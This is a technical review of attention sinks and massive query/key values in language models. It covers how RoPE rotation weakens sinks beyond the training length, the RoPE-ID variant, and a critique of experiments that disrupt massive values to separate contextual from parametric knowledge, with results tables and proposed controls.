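Pair 118 in Gemma 7B and pair 12 in Phi-1 separate attention sinks from ordinary tokens. A head needs this separation because the softmax forces it to attend to something even when no token is relevant. Models with RoPE appear to lose their sinks on texts longer than those they were trained on, which may explain why they fail on such texts.

### Why a head needs a default

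Suppose a head gives high scores to people's names, and the text contains none. If 1,000 keys all score about the same, the head's output is the average of 1,000 unrelated value vectors, and the layer adds this noise to the residual stream. The head adds almost nothing if one token instead receives nearly all the weight and has a value vector close to zero. The first token works well for this because every later token can attend to it.

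*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* tests this idea on small Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters. It counts a head as having a sink if the first token receives more than 30% of attention on average, and 18.2% of heads in the standard model met this threshold. The researchers gave each head an extra learned key with a value vector fixed at zero. With this change, 73.3% of heads had a sink at the extra key and none had one at the first token, while the model predicted text equally well. When the fixed value vector was large instead of zero, 1.5% of heads had a sink at the extra key and 25.9% had one at the first token. This indicates that sinks form where attention adds little to the output.

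Removing the requirement that attention weights add up to one removes most sinks. When the researchers replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which converts each score to a weight independently of the others, only 0.4% of heads had a sink. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to add up to one, 30.2% did. In models with one billion parameters, the sigmoid lowered the share of heads with a sink from 45.1% to 2.5%, but slightly raised the validation loss, from 3.07 to 3.10.

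### A short key and two opposed clusters

To serve as a default, one key has to outscore the others for nearly every query. In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an arrangement that achieves this, which they found in Llama 3 8B and checked in Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B. It is simpler than having a key that points the same way as queries of all kinds, which might seem necessary.

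Before rotation, these models show the same Q/K concentration that *TriAttention* found in Qwen3-8B. In Llama 3, a single direction (the first principal component) accounts for over 75% of a cluster's variance on average, ranging from about half to nearly all. The researchers measure variance from the origin, so a component that all the vectors share counts in full. If all the vectors had the same length, 75% would put a typical vector about 30 degrees from the main direction.

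The query and key clusters lie on partly opposite sides of the origin, and the average cosine between a query and a key is slightly negative. An ordinary key therefore tends to get a negative score. The first token's key vector is unusually short, so its score is close to zero for any query. This is higher than the negative scores of ordinary keys, so the first token gets the most attention.

The softmax does not cancel the centre of the keys here, because the sink's key lacks it. Leaving rotation aside, and with k̄ and k̃_n again for an ordinary key's centre and remainder, the scores are:

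score of an ordinary key: (q · k̄ + q · k̃_n) / √d
score of the sink's key: about 0

If q · k̄ is negative, it acts as a penalty on every key except the sink's, and a key gets more weight than the sink only if its remainder k̃_n makes up for the penalty. A relevant key can get more weight than the other keys even if it is only roughly at right angles to the query, as long as the others point away from the query.

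A plausible function of massive values is to produce this penalty. Large, steady components that point in opposite directions in queries and keys lower the scores of ordinary keys, and in a slow pair they do so even over long distances. In a fast pair, the same components would penalise ordinary keys at some distances and favour them at others.

Accounts differ on whether the sink's key is only short or also points towards the queries. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* attributes the sink to the angle between the key and the queries. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, the first key is short, but it has a much higher cosine with later queries than other keys do. Phi-1 has two sinks, a marker at the start of the text and the first line break, 204 tokens later. Both fit either account, because their keys align with the average query in pair 12 and are also short. In Jonasson's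 plot of that pair, they lie close to the origin.

The published vectors for Gemma 7B's apostrophe head show that about three quarters of the first token's score advantage over an ordinary key next to the query comes from the low scores of ordinary keys, and the rest from the alignment of the first token's key. If that key were exactly zero in pair 118, the advantage would fall from 6.9 to 5.3, and the first token would get about 200 times as much weight as the ordinary key instead of 1,000 times.

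### What rotation does past the training length

RoPE turns each key by an angle that depends on its position, so a tight cluster of keys spreads out along circles around the origin. Within the training length, this does not harm the sink. Wertheimer and colleagues found that rotation made the average cosine between queries and keys even more negative, and that the cosine rose only past the training length. That length is 2,000 tokens for OLMo and 8,000 for the other two models.

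Past that point, the clusters begin to overlap and some ordinary keys get positive scores. In Llama 3, the share of attention on the sink fell sharply beyond 8,000 tokens and approached zero on much longer texts, while the highest score for any key rose steadily. Neither change appeared when the researchers recomputed attention from the same vectors before rotation, which suggests that rotation causes both.

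Pair 118 shows how a single slow pair can produce this reversal. If its vectors stay the same on texts longer than those in training, the score formula gives:

| Distance in tokens | Ordinary key | First token's key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.3 | 1.6 |
| 8,192 | −6.4 | 1.3 |
| 12,000 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| 19,800 | 8.8 | −2.1 |

The first token loses its advantage when it is about 12,000 tokens behind the query, roughly one and a half times the training length. At 19,800 tokens, the components that kept ordinary keys below the sink raise them above it by nearly 11 points. Other pairs also affect the head's scores, but they would have to offset a very large change to keep the first token ahead.

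Wertheimer and colleagues also prove a theorem about how far the clusters disperse. It uses the stable rank, which is the total squared length of a set of vectors divided by the part that lies along their strongest direction. The stable rank is 1 if all the vectors lie along a single line and d if they spread equally in all d directions. The theorem assumes that the keys in a head are all multiples of one vector before rotation, and that their lengths do not fluctuate too much from token to token. As the text grows without limit, rotation then multiplies the stable rank by

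2 / (largest share of the vector's squared length in any one pair)

The proof relies on the fact that rotation leaves the total squared length unchanged but shrinks the part along the strongest direction, because each pair's share ends up spread evenly over the two dimensions of its plane. The stable rank doubles if the whole vector lies in one pair, and grows by a factor of 128 if the vector is spread evenly over the 64 pairs of a 128-channel head.

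By this measure, keys with massive values disperse less than keys without them, since more of their length lies in one pair. This does not protect the sink, because even when a vector lies entirely in one pair and its stable rank only doubles, its keys end up spread evenly around a circle, and half of them point towards any given query. The theorem also does not give the length at which this happens. For a pair that rotates slowly, that length may be far greater than that of any text the model processes.

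The timing of the decline is good evidence that rotation weakens sinks, but weaker evidence that losing the sink causes the model to fail, because the same rotation also disrupts how heads match queries to relevant keys. A more direct test would restore the sink's share of attention on a long text without changing the other scores.

### RoPE-ID

Wertheimer and colleagues instead designed a variant of RoPE that should preserve the sink. They argue that it must keep the clusters somewhat separated however long the text is, and that longer texts must not bring the clusters closer together than they came during training.

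Their variant, RoPE-ID (for "in distribution"), rotates half of each head's channels and leaves the other half unrotated, which keeps the clusters apart. Each rotated pair completes a turn in between 32 and 2,048 tokens, so even the slowest makes two full turns within the training length of 4,096 tokens. The method also multiplies the attention scores by a factor that grows with the length of the text, reaching about 1.3 at 16,000 tokens. This scaling compensates for the larger number of keys in longer texts. Even if the clusters never moved, four times as many ordinary keys would together take four times as much weight relative to any single key.

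The researchers trained models with one and three billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and tested them on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks such as finding a hidden sentence in a long text. The average scores were:

| Method | 1B, 4K tokens | 1B, 8K | 1B, 16K | 3B, 4K | 3B, 8K | 3B, 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, base 500,000 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 46.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| RoPE on half the channels | 43.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
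| Fast pairs only | 16.0 | 7.6 | 2.4 | 28.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| RoPE-ID without scaling | 39.2 | 29.7 | 14.3 | 44.9 | 37.5 | 22.0 |
| RoPE-ID with scaling | 39.2 | 35.6 | 30.8 | 44.9 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| YaRN | 40.2 | 35.6 | 30.3 | 43.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 |

RoPE on half the channels is close to the p-RoPE that Barbero and colleagues proposed. It performed best at the training length but collapsed at twice that length, so leaving some channels unrotated is not enough if the others include slow pairs that reach new angles on longer texts. The "fast pairs only" model avoids new angles by using a base of 652, close to the value Liu and colleagues identified in 2023. Its performance declined more gradually but was poor even at 4,096 tokens.

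Both conditions therefore seem necessary, but the results don't show that the sink is the reason. RoPE-ID also prevents unfamiliar angles from disturbing any other comparison between a query and a key. Much of its success at 16,000 tokens comes from scaling the attention scores. Without that scaling, the smaller model's result falls by more than half.

RoPE-ID also does not clearly improve on YaRN, which slows the rotation of an already trained model to fit a longer text. On LongBench, which uses more realistic tasks, RoPE-ID scored higher than YaRN at 16,000 tokens in the smaller model (15.8 against 14.1) but lower in the larger one (17.9 against 19.6). YaRN had an advantage in these tests because the researchers gave it the length of the text beforehand.

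The slowest rotation speed strongly affected the smaller model's RULER score at 16,000 tokens, which fell from 30.8 to 16.1 when the slowest pair made one turn in 4,096 tokens instead of two. Rotating only a quarter of the channels raised the score to 36.4, but rotating an eighth reduced it to 2.2. The researchers suggest that a model with too few fast channels learns to infer position from the slow drift of its vectors, a method that does not carry over to longer texts.

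### Noise from fast pairs

Models can also fail on long texts while the sink remains intact. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, attribute long-context failures to a conflict between two requirements of attention. A query should prefer the same key wherever the keys are, and its score should change noticeably when a key moves by one token. Fast pairs help with the second requirement but interfere with the first.

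Over a long range of distances, the sum of the fast pairs' contributions behaves like random noise with a mean of about zero and a variance of half the sum of the pairs' squared amplitudes. Suppose the slow pairs score the right key 3 points above a wrong one, and the fast pairs' contributions to that difference have a combined amplitude of 3. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 2.1, and the wrong key scores higher at about 8% of distances. Doubling the fast pairs' amplitude raises this to 24%. Reducing their amplitude makes the ranking more stable but makes neighbouring positions harder to tell apart.

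A pair counts as fast only if it makes enough turns within the text to produce this kind of noise, so longer texts have more fast pairs. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the calibration of their bounds, any given comparison between two keys has a maximum text length. Beyond that length, either the preference reverses too often or the difference between neighbouring positions is always too small. Unlike several earlier analyses, theirs allows some pairs to be much larger than others, as they are in heads with massive values.

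To see which weakness matters in practice, they measured both weaknesses in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 49 task settings. Reasoning tasks were relatively more prone to reversed preferences, and tasks that require finding one of several similar items were more prone to confusing neighbouring positions. They then weakened, strengthened or stopped the rotation of the fast pairs in selected heads, depending on the task. Accuracy improved in 63% of settings for Qwen3, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 65% for Llama 3.1, by up to 25 points.

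Those gains come from the best of several adjustments that the researchers tried on the same examples. Even if the adjustments only added noise, the better of two would beat the original model about two thirds of the time. The success rate is therefore weak evidence for the theory, though a gain of 20 points is harder to explain by chance.

The two explanations partly overlap. When a sink scores lower than an ordinary key, as happens in pair 118 at 12,000 tokens, the preference between two keys has reversed. However, that reversal comes from the steady rotation of one large slow pair, whereas Wu and colleagues emphasise noise from many fast ones. The training length also has no special role in their theory. It can explain errors that become more common as texts grow, including texts within the training length, but not a RULER score that drops from 39.7 to almost zero when texts are twice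 as long as those in training. The account based on sinks and unfamiliar angles fits that sudden drop better.

### Producing a sink at another position

If rotation can break a sink, it might seem that RoPE also creates it. The most direct evidence against this comes from *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, which reports on small models trained with six types of position encoding. All of them developed sinks, and the RoPE model had the fewest:

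| Position encoding | Heads with a sink at the first token |
|---|---|
| RoPE | 18.2% |
| None (NoPE) | 20.4% |
| ALiBi (a fixed penalty for distance) | 20.8% |
| Fixed sines and cosines | 32.7% |
| Learned position vectors | 33.1% |
| Learned bias for each distance | 35.5% |

The model in the last row trained poorly, but the others predicted text about equally well.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026, *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*) looked for the cause of attention sinks in five existing models, all with RoPE. They used 100 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens and the same 30% criterion. In one test, they rotated the first token's key as if the token were at a random later position. The share of heads with a sink hardly changed in four models (in Llama 2 7B, it went from 93.1% to 92.7%), but it rose from 3.4% to 15.3% in Mistral 7B.

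This test shows that the sink does not depend on the precise angles of the fast pairs, but it gives little evidence about the slow pairs, where massive values usually occur. Moving a key by at most 63 positions turns each of Llama 2's 18 slowest pairs by less than five degrees, so a sink that relied on them would survive.

Their other experiments are more informative. Under the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output contains its own value vector and nothing else. Kiya and colleagues imposed the same condition on the 16th token, in every layer, and left the rest of the model unchanged. A sink appeared there:

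| Model | Heads with a sink at token 16, normally | When token 16 attends only to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | 15.1% |

Massive activations appeared at the same token, and the original sink at the first token largely remained. Applying the change only in early layers reproduced most of the effect.

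Kiya and colleagues suspected that the important condition was the unmixed value vector rather than the attention weights. They tested this with texts that repeat a single token, which makes all value vectors identical, so their average is the same vector however the head distributes its attention. Massive activations appeared at every position, but attention spread across the text because no single token stood out. When they inserted one different token near the start, sinks and massive activations appeared at the tokens before it and subsided after it. This pattern was consistent in three models, but weaker and more dependent on the choice of tokens in Mistral and Pythia.

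Massive activations can turn a token into an attention sink. After the normalisation before each attention layer, little remains of the token's vector except the massive dimensions. W_K therefore maps all such tokens to nearly the same key. That key differs from all ordinary keys, and training can give it high attention scores with ordinary queries.

Where a sink forms can also depend on the token itself. Many models add a start marker before the text. When Kiya and colleagues swapped this marker with the 16th token, 63.8% of heads in Mistral had a sink at the marker's new position and only 16.8% had one at the first position. In Llama 2, each position had a sink in most heads.

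### GPT-2 and residual stream dimension 447

GPT-2 doesn't use rotation. Instead, it adds a learned position vector to each token vector before the first layer. It has no massive value stripes, but it still has a strong sink, which involves a very large activation in residual stream dimension 447 at the first token. Raising this activation just before the attention layers increases the attention the first token receives in nearly every head from layer 4 on.

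In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the sink to the first layer's feed-forward network, which processes each token separately after attention. This network amplifies the first position's vector to extreme values in dimensions 138, 378 and 447. In later layers, W_K converts these values into a key that points in the same direction as the head's query bias. Their dot product raises the first token's score by the same amount for every query.

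They tested each step on 300 short texts of ordinary language, mathematics and code, and measured how much attention tokens in the second half of a text gave to the first token:

| Change to the model | Average attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Remove the first token's own embedding | 56.1% |
| Remove the query biases | 25.1% |
| Replace the first position's vector with the second's | 1.7% |
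| Zero the key weights for dimensions 138, 378 and 447 | 36.7% |
| Zero the key weights for three random dimensions | 56.3% |

The sink therefore depends on the first position, not on the token there. Dimension 447 is only part of the mechanism. About 65% of the sink remains even without the key weights for all three large dimensions, and Ran-Milo and colleagues do not know what else contributes.

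The arithmetic resembles that of Gemma 7B's apostrophe head, despite the different architecture. In both models, the term written earlier as S_Δ(q̄, k̃) combines a steady part of the queries with a key that differs from the ordinary ones. GPT-2 gets the steady part from a query bias. Llama and Gemma have no such bias, but Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that models without one could build a constant into the queries through W_Q. Massive query values that hold steady across tokens would provide that constant. They are one way to implement a sink, and RoPE affects which pairs can keep it working over long distances, but a model can have a sink without either.

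## What breaks when massive values are disrupted

Attention sinks are one plausible use of massive values. Jin and colleagues argue that massive values also help a model use contextual knowledge (information in the prompt) and matter much less for parametric knowledge (facts stored in the weights). Their main evidence comes from overwriting the largest query and key components of three models. Accuracy collapsed on tasks that depend on the prompt and fell moderately on factual questions. However, the two groups of tasks also differ in prompt length, answer format and the score expected from guessing.

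### Overwriting one component per token and head

During prefill, a language model processes the whole prompt and fills the KV cache. During decoding, it then generates the answer one token at a time. Jin and colleagues altered only the prefill phase because they expected that altering both would damage the model's basic ability to produce text.

For token i and head j, they replaced the largest component of the query with the mean of the whole query tensor, which contains every component for every token and head:

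q_{i,j,c} → mean(Q),  where c is the channel with the largest q_{i,j,c}

They did the same to the keys. Positive and negative components largely cancel in such a mean, so the new value is probably close to zero. The altered keys stay in the cache, so the model also uses them while it writes its answer, even though the new tokens' queries are intact.

This procedure overwrites exactly one component per token and head. The five-times rule that defines massive values in the same paper instead selects channels by their norm over a whole text, and a head can have several such channels or none. The procedure therefore changes even heads without massive values, and in heads with several it leaves all but one in place.

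The overwritten channel can also differ from token to token, which can create differences between keys that were nearly the same. Suppose two keys have (10, 9) and (9, 10) in their two largest channels and match in all others. The query has (2, 1) in those two channels and its largest component elsewhere. The two channels contribute 29 and 28 to the keys' scores before division by √d. Replacing each key's largest component with zero leaves (0, 9) and (9, 0), which contribute 9 and 18. The second key's score is now 9 higher than the first's instead of 1 lower. Overwriting the same channel at every token would avoid this side effect.

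### Large losses on some tasks, smaller ones on others

Four tasks test contextual knowledge. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and AQUA-RAT consists of algebra problems with five answer options. For IMDB, the model has to classify film reviews as positive or negative. In passkey retrieval, it has to repeat a number hidden in meaningless filler text.

The tests of parametric knowledge used 1,496 true-or-false statements about the locations of cities and 200 yes-or-no questions in each of four other categories. A language model wrote the yes-or-no questions, and people checked them. A typical question is whether Linux is an open-source operating system.

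The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the disruption:

| Task | Gemma2-9B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| AQUA-RAT | 63.8 → 16.5 | 53.5 → 9.7 | 56.7 → 19.7 |
| Passkey, 6 digits, up to 128 tokens | 100 → 2 | 100 → 9 | 100 → 9 |
| Passkey, 12 digits, up to 256 tokens | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1 |
| Passkey, 48 digits, up to 1,024 tokens | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
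| IMDB | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Cities | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Sports | 91.0 → 73.5 | 95.0 → 74.5 | 95.0 → 74.0 |
| Art | 84.0 → 68.0 | 93.5 → 64.0 | 96.0 → 69.5 |
| Technology | 81.0 → 72.0 | 92.5 → 74.9 | 90.0 → 71.0 |
| Celebrity | 92.5 → 82.0 | 95.0 → 73.0 | 93.5 → 71.0 |

As a control, Jin and colleagues overwrote small components instead. No score in the table fell by more than 1.2 points.

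The choice of replacement value made little difference. In Llama 3, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 4.0% with the mean, 1.6% with zero and 2.7% with the minimum. In Gemma 2, it was 14.7% with the maximum and 15.1% with the mean. The maximum must be taken over more than the vector itself, because replacing a vector's largest component with that vector's maximum would change nothing. Enlarging the component therefore seems to do as much harm as shrinking it. Both replacements remove the component's variation from token to token, which may matter more than its size. The results may also be similar because accuracy had little further to fall.

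Disrupting massive values also degraded Llama 3's text, raising perplexity from 8.4 to 112.6 on IMDB, from 3.2 to 10.3 on AQUA-RAT and from 4.2 to 8.4 on GSM8K. Jin and colleagues take this as further evidence that massive values matter for contextual tasks, but they report no perplexity for the factual questions, so these figures cannot show whether disruption harms contextual tasks more than factual ones.

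### How much of the gap comes from scoring

All five factual tasks have two possible answers. If the true and false cases are about equally common, guessing earns 50%. Gemma 2's fall on Cities from 99.7% to 76.4% then takes it from 49.7 points above chance to 26.4, a loss of nearly half its margin. The same calculation for the other factual tasks gives:

| Share of the margin over chance lost | Gemma2-9B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
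|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 47% | 23% | 34% |
| Sports | 43% | 46% | 47% |
| Art | 47% | 68% | 58% |
| Technology | 29% | 41% | 48% |
| Celebrity | 25% | 49% | 52% |

These losses in factual recall are larger than the "subtle" effects the paper describes. The losses on GSM8K, where guessing scores almost nothing, are larger still, at 81–95% of the original score. On AQUA-RAT, where guessing scores 20%, all three models lost their entire advantage over guessing.

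Part of the remaining gap could arise because some tasks require many correct steps in a row. Suppose the disruption turned 40% of a model's decisions into guesses, whatever the kind of knowledge. On yes-or-no questions, half of the guesses would be right, so a model that was perfect before would score 80%. Ignoring lucky guesses, its chance of getting every digit of a six-digit passkey right would be 0.6⁶, or 5%. The chance would be 0.2% for twelve digits and 13% for a mathematics problem with four steps. The measured ranges across the three models were 64–88% on the factual tasks, 2–9% and 0–1% on the two shorter passkeys, and 4–16% on GSM8K.

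Real errors are unlikely to be independent, so this is only an illustration. But it shows that one level of general damage could produce most of the pattern in the results, without any special role for contextual knowledge.

IMDB does not fit this explanation. A review has two possible labels, as a factual question does, so the same damage should leave accuracy around 80%, but it fell to between 1.8% and 11%. Misjudging reviews cannot explain these scores either, because a model that could not tell praise from criticism would still get about half of them right. To score 1.8% while always choosing a label, Gemma 2 would have to recognise the sentiment of more than 98% of the reviews and then give the opposite answer.

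The examples in the paper's appendix suggest a simpler cause: the models often did not answer the question. Gemma 2 congratulated the user on planning to make a film and offered to help brainstorm. Llama 3 sometimes wrote more film criticism, and in one case it repeated its instructions in the first person.

With its massive values disrupted, Qwen2.5 suggested continuing a story with a scene in which a character named Lena discusses Ingmar Bergman at a film festival in Stockholm. One of the IMDB reviews that Jin and colleagues reproduce mentions Lena, Stockholm and Bergman. If this was the review in the prompt, the model evidently used some of its content but did not follow the request to classify it.

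Losing track of an instruction is a failure to use the prompt, so the IMDB result supports a weak version of the claim about contextual knowledge. But the IMDB task makes this failure especially damaging, because the instruction comes first, in a system prompt, and is followed by a long review that contains no question. The factual tasks use short yes-or-no questions, so a model that could no longer use any instructions might still answer "yes" when asked whether Linux is open source.

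### Short prompts can fail too

Prompt length alone does not explain the collapse, because six-digit passkeys failed in prompts of fewer than 128 tokens. A reasoning test in the appendix uses even shorter prompts. It gives two inequalities, such as A > B and B > C, asks how A relates to C, and offers three options. Jin and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.03 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.59 to 0.12 in Mistral-7B. (They print these numbers as percentages, but the text makes sense only if they are fractions.)

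Of the paper's contextual tasks, this one has prompts most like those of the factual tasks, and its results favour the paper's interpretation. But guessing among three options would score 33%, and both scores are far lower. As on IMDB, the models must either have often failed to give a valid answer or have systematically chosen the wrong option. The results don't show whether the models failed to reason or failed to answer in the required form.

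The grouping of tasks also raises doubts. According to the paper's appendix, passkey retrieval does "not require contextual knowledge understanding ability", only locating the number, yet in the main text it is one of the tests of that ability. Mathematics problems depend on arithmetic learned during training as well as on the numbers in the prompt. Even factual questions require attention between tokens, since a model judging whether Tokyo is in Japan has to combine information from both names. The disrupted models still did this better than chance, so their attention was not completely broken.

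### The control hardly changes anything

Overwriting the smallest components is a poor comparison for disrupting massive values. The smallest components are already close to zero, so overwriting them should do little harm to any model. In a hypothetical head with 127 channels whose values follow a normal distribution and one channel ten times their typical size, the large channel holds about 44% of the vector's squared length, and the 20 smallest channels together hold about 0.1%. When Jin and colleagues overwrote between 1 and 20 of the smallest components in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy stayed between 75% and 85% on GSM8K and above 90% on IMDB.

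The researchers probably selected the "smallest" components by size, although the paper's formulas select by signed value. Under the formulas, the smallest components would be the most negative, which can be as large in size as the biggest positive ones, so the control would be stronger. Reversing the signs of both channels in a rotary pair, in queries and keys alike, leaves every score unchanged, so training has no reason to prefer positive massive values. About half of them should therefore be negative, and overwriting 20 of the most negative components per vector should do great damage, but the control did none.

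One Gemma 2 result might come closer to a fair control. When the researchers replaced small components with the maximum, accuracy on GSM8K was 81.4%, practically the same as in the intact model. The paper does not specify where the maximum comes from. If it came from the whole tensor, they inserted a large false value into every query and key with almost no effect on accuracy, which would suggest that disturbing a massive channel is worse than disturbing another channel by a similar amount. If it was the largest of the small components, the inserted value was small as well.

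A control also has to match the change in scores, not just the change in the vectors. Massive values tend to occur in the same channels in queries and keys, so they multiply each other. If the large channel holds 10 in both vectors, setting it to zero in the key changes the dot product by 100. A change of the same length in a random direction would typically change it by about 13, because most of that change falls on channels where the query is small. The comparison should use differences between the scores of different keys, since the softmax cancels any change that is the same for every key.

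Without such a control, the experiment mainly shows that large components have large effects. That is informative, because a large channel could in principle have added only a constant that cancels. But it does not show what the massive values do in an intact model.

### Disruption could also break attention sinks

One possible explanation, unrelated to the type of knowledge, is the loss of attention sinks. The vectors that Barbero and colleagues published for the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B show how this loss might happen. In pair 118, an ordinary query is (−4.1, 11.3), an ordinary key is (11.2, −3.5) and the first token's key is (−2.5, 1.3).

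Suppose that 11.3 and 11.2 are the largest components of their vectors, that zeros replace them, and that the first token's key loses a component in some other pair. The products in pair 118 then become:

ordinary key: (−4.1 × 0) + (0 × −3.5) = 0
first token's key: (−4.1 × −2.5) + (0 × 1.3) = 10.3

After division by 16, the first token's advantage is 0.6 instead of 6.9. In a text of 100 tokens, if the other pairs contribute equally to every score, its share of attention falls from about 91% to 2%. The head then no longer defaults to the first token and adds noise to the residual stream.

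If many heads failed in this way, the resulting noise would harm all kinds of tasks, but probably most of all those where the model has to track many details or write a long answer. Jin and colleagues did not measure attention to the first token, so this remains a hypothesis. Their result with the maximum does not fit the hypothesis neatly, because larger opposed components in pair 118 would strengthen the sink. However, a head that attends to almost nothing but the sink would also be useless.

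### Questions with false context

In another experiment, Jin and colleagues made the two kinds of knowledge conflict. They added false statements to questions about cities, for example that geographical knowledge had changed and New York was now a city in the United Kingdom. The model then had to answer whether New York was still in the United States, and they counted the real-world answer as correct.

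Given misleading context, the intact Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B got about 50% right, while the disrupted versions did clearly better than chance. Jin and colleagues conclude that the disrupted models cannot process this context, so they fall back on what they learned in training.

This is better evidence than the main table because the intact and disrupted models answer the same questions in the same format. General damage would also tend to push accuracy towards 50%, not away from it. An improvement suggests that the false statement lost influence while some factual knowledge remained.

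The result has other possible explanations. The correct answer in the published example is "yes". If that is true of most questions, a disrupted model that outputs "yes" more often would appear more accurate. Separate results for true and false statements would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only overall accuracy.

The intact models could also have scored 50% without guessing, although Jin and colleagues assume that they were guessing. A model that always followed the false statement would score 0%, and one that always ignored it would score close to 100%, so a model that followed it on some questions and ignored it on others could score 50%.

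Later research makes it plausible that a model follows false context on some questions and stored knowledge on others. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested undamaged models on prompts that repeat the same assertion many times after a question. Some answers changed almost immediately, some changed only after many repetitions, and others never changed. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions about the model, its internal state at the answer converges to a limit as the repetitions increase, and that this limit depends on the question. A question-by-question comparison would show whether disruption mainly changes the answers that had followed the false context.

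Jin and colleagues connect their result to earlier work that assigns context and stored facts to distinct regions of a network. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) gives reason for caution, because it reports that the same component of a model can contribute to both kinds of knowledge. If this also applies to the channels with massive values, a large loss on contextual tasks would not show that these channels handle only context, and the substantial losses on factual questions would be unsurprising.

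### The quantization comparison

For their last line of evidence, Jin and colleagues quantized Llama 3 8B with three established methods. AWQ protects weights that it identifies as important. SmoothQuant rescales activations and weights to make the activations less extreme, without changing the result of the computation before rounding. GPTQ has no specific protection for large values.

Models quantized with AWQ or SmoothQuant kept their accuracy on all tasks. With GPTQ, accuracy fell to about 75% of its original level on GSM8K and AQUA-RAT but changed little on the factual tasks. The researchers think this confirms that contextual tasks depend on massive values.

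The comparison is too indirect to show that. All three methods compress weight matrices throughout the model, so they can introduce errors far from the queries and keys. SmoothQuant deals with large activations in the inputs to weight matrices. These activations come before the queries and keys and include the residual stream's outlier features. The methods also differ in precision, since SmoothQuant normally uses eight bits for both weights and activations, whereas AWQ and GPTQ typically store weights in about four bits and do not quantize activations.

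AWQ and GPTQ are therefore more closely matched, but AWQ's advantage could come from any of the weights it protects. The same scoring problem also applies here, since rounding errors should damage a long calculation more than a single yes-or-no answer.

The KIVI experiment on Llama-2-13B isolates the keys better, because the two versions compared differed only in how they grouped the keys. Answers in CoQA, the test it used, come from a passage in the prompt, so the advantage of grouping by channel is evidence that large key channels matter for a contextual task. This result does not show that they matter less for factual recall.

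### What a fair test would need

A fair test would separate the source of the answer from its format. Four questions about an invented delivery company illustrate the design. Each would follow the same text, which mentions that the company's depot is in Zagreb:

| Answer format | Answer in the weights | Answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Is Zagreb in Croatia? | Is the depot in Zagreb? |
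| One name | Which country is Zagreb in? | Which city is the depot in? |

If massive values mainly serve contextual knowledge, disrupting them should lower accuracy more in the right-hand column than in the left, in both rows. If disruption mainly impairs the ability to produce an exact answer, accuracy should fall more in the bottom row than in the top, in both columns. Researchers would also need to count invalid answers separately from wrong ones, and vary the text length to see how much distance matters.

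Researchers could overwrite only the channels that meet the five-times rule. As a control, they could change other channels at the same tokens by enough to shift the differences between attention scores by the same amount. They could also restrict the disruption to particular heads to see whether the damage comes from heads that fetch information or from a general loss of attention sinks. Perplexity on ordinary text would measure overall harm.

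A later paper, *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, uses controls of this kind to study heads that fetch a needed token from far back in the text. It compares removing chosen channels with removing an equal number of random ones, repeats the removal in other heads of the same layers, and checks perplexity on plain text. But it selects channels by rotation speed or by the size of their query weights, not by the size of the queries and keys themselves. It also includes no factual questions, so it cannot test whether massive values matter more for contextual than for parametric knowledge.

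## Whether size or rotation speed identifies the channels retrieval needs

The largest query and key channels usually rotate slowly, so an experiment that removes large channels also removes slow ones. If the model then fails, either property could be the reason. Experiments on retrieval heads, which fetch a needed token from far back in the text, suggest rotation speed matters more than size. However, these experiments measure a channel's size by its weights, whereas massive values are large activations.

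### Masking the slow channels of retrieval heads

Chiang and Yogatama (2025) argue in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* that fast-rotating channels are of little use for finding distant tokens. Because the distance to the right token varies so widely, a fast-rotating pair of channels could have turned to any angle and cannot reliably raise that token's score.

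They tested this in the instruction-tuned versions of three models. Each prompt contained a question and 20 documents, only one of which held the answer. They selected the heads that attend strongly from the question and answer to the documents, and masked 16 or 32 of the 128 channels in those heads. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

| Channels masked | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
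| None | 54.1 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| 16 fastest | 55.0 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| 32 fastest | 53.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| 16 slowest | 27.7 | 46.2 | 19.9 |
| 32 slowest | 15.2 | 36.6 | 0.6 |

Masking the 32 fastest channels lowered accuracy by less than 2.2 points, while masking the 32 slowest left Qwen2.5 with almost no correct answers. In Llama 3.1, the effect also depended on how far the answer was from the question. With the 16 slowest channels masked, accuracy fell from 60.5% to 13.8% when the answer was in the first document, but rose slightly, from 48.6% to 52.0%, when it was in the last document, right before the question. OLMo-2 showed a similar but weaker contrast, whereas Qwen2.5 scored about 20% wherever the answer was.

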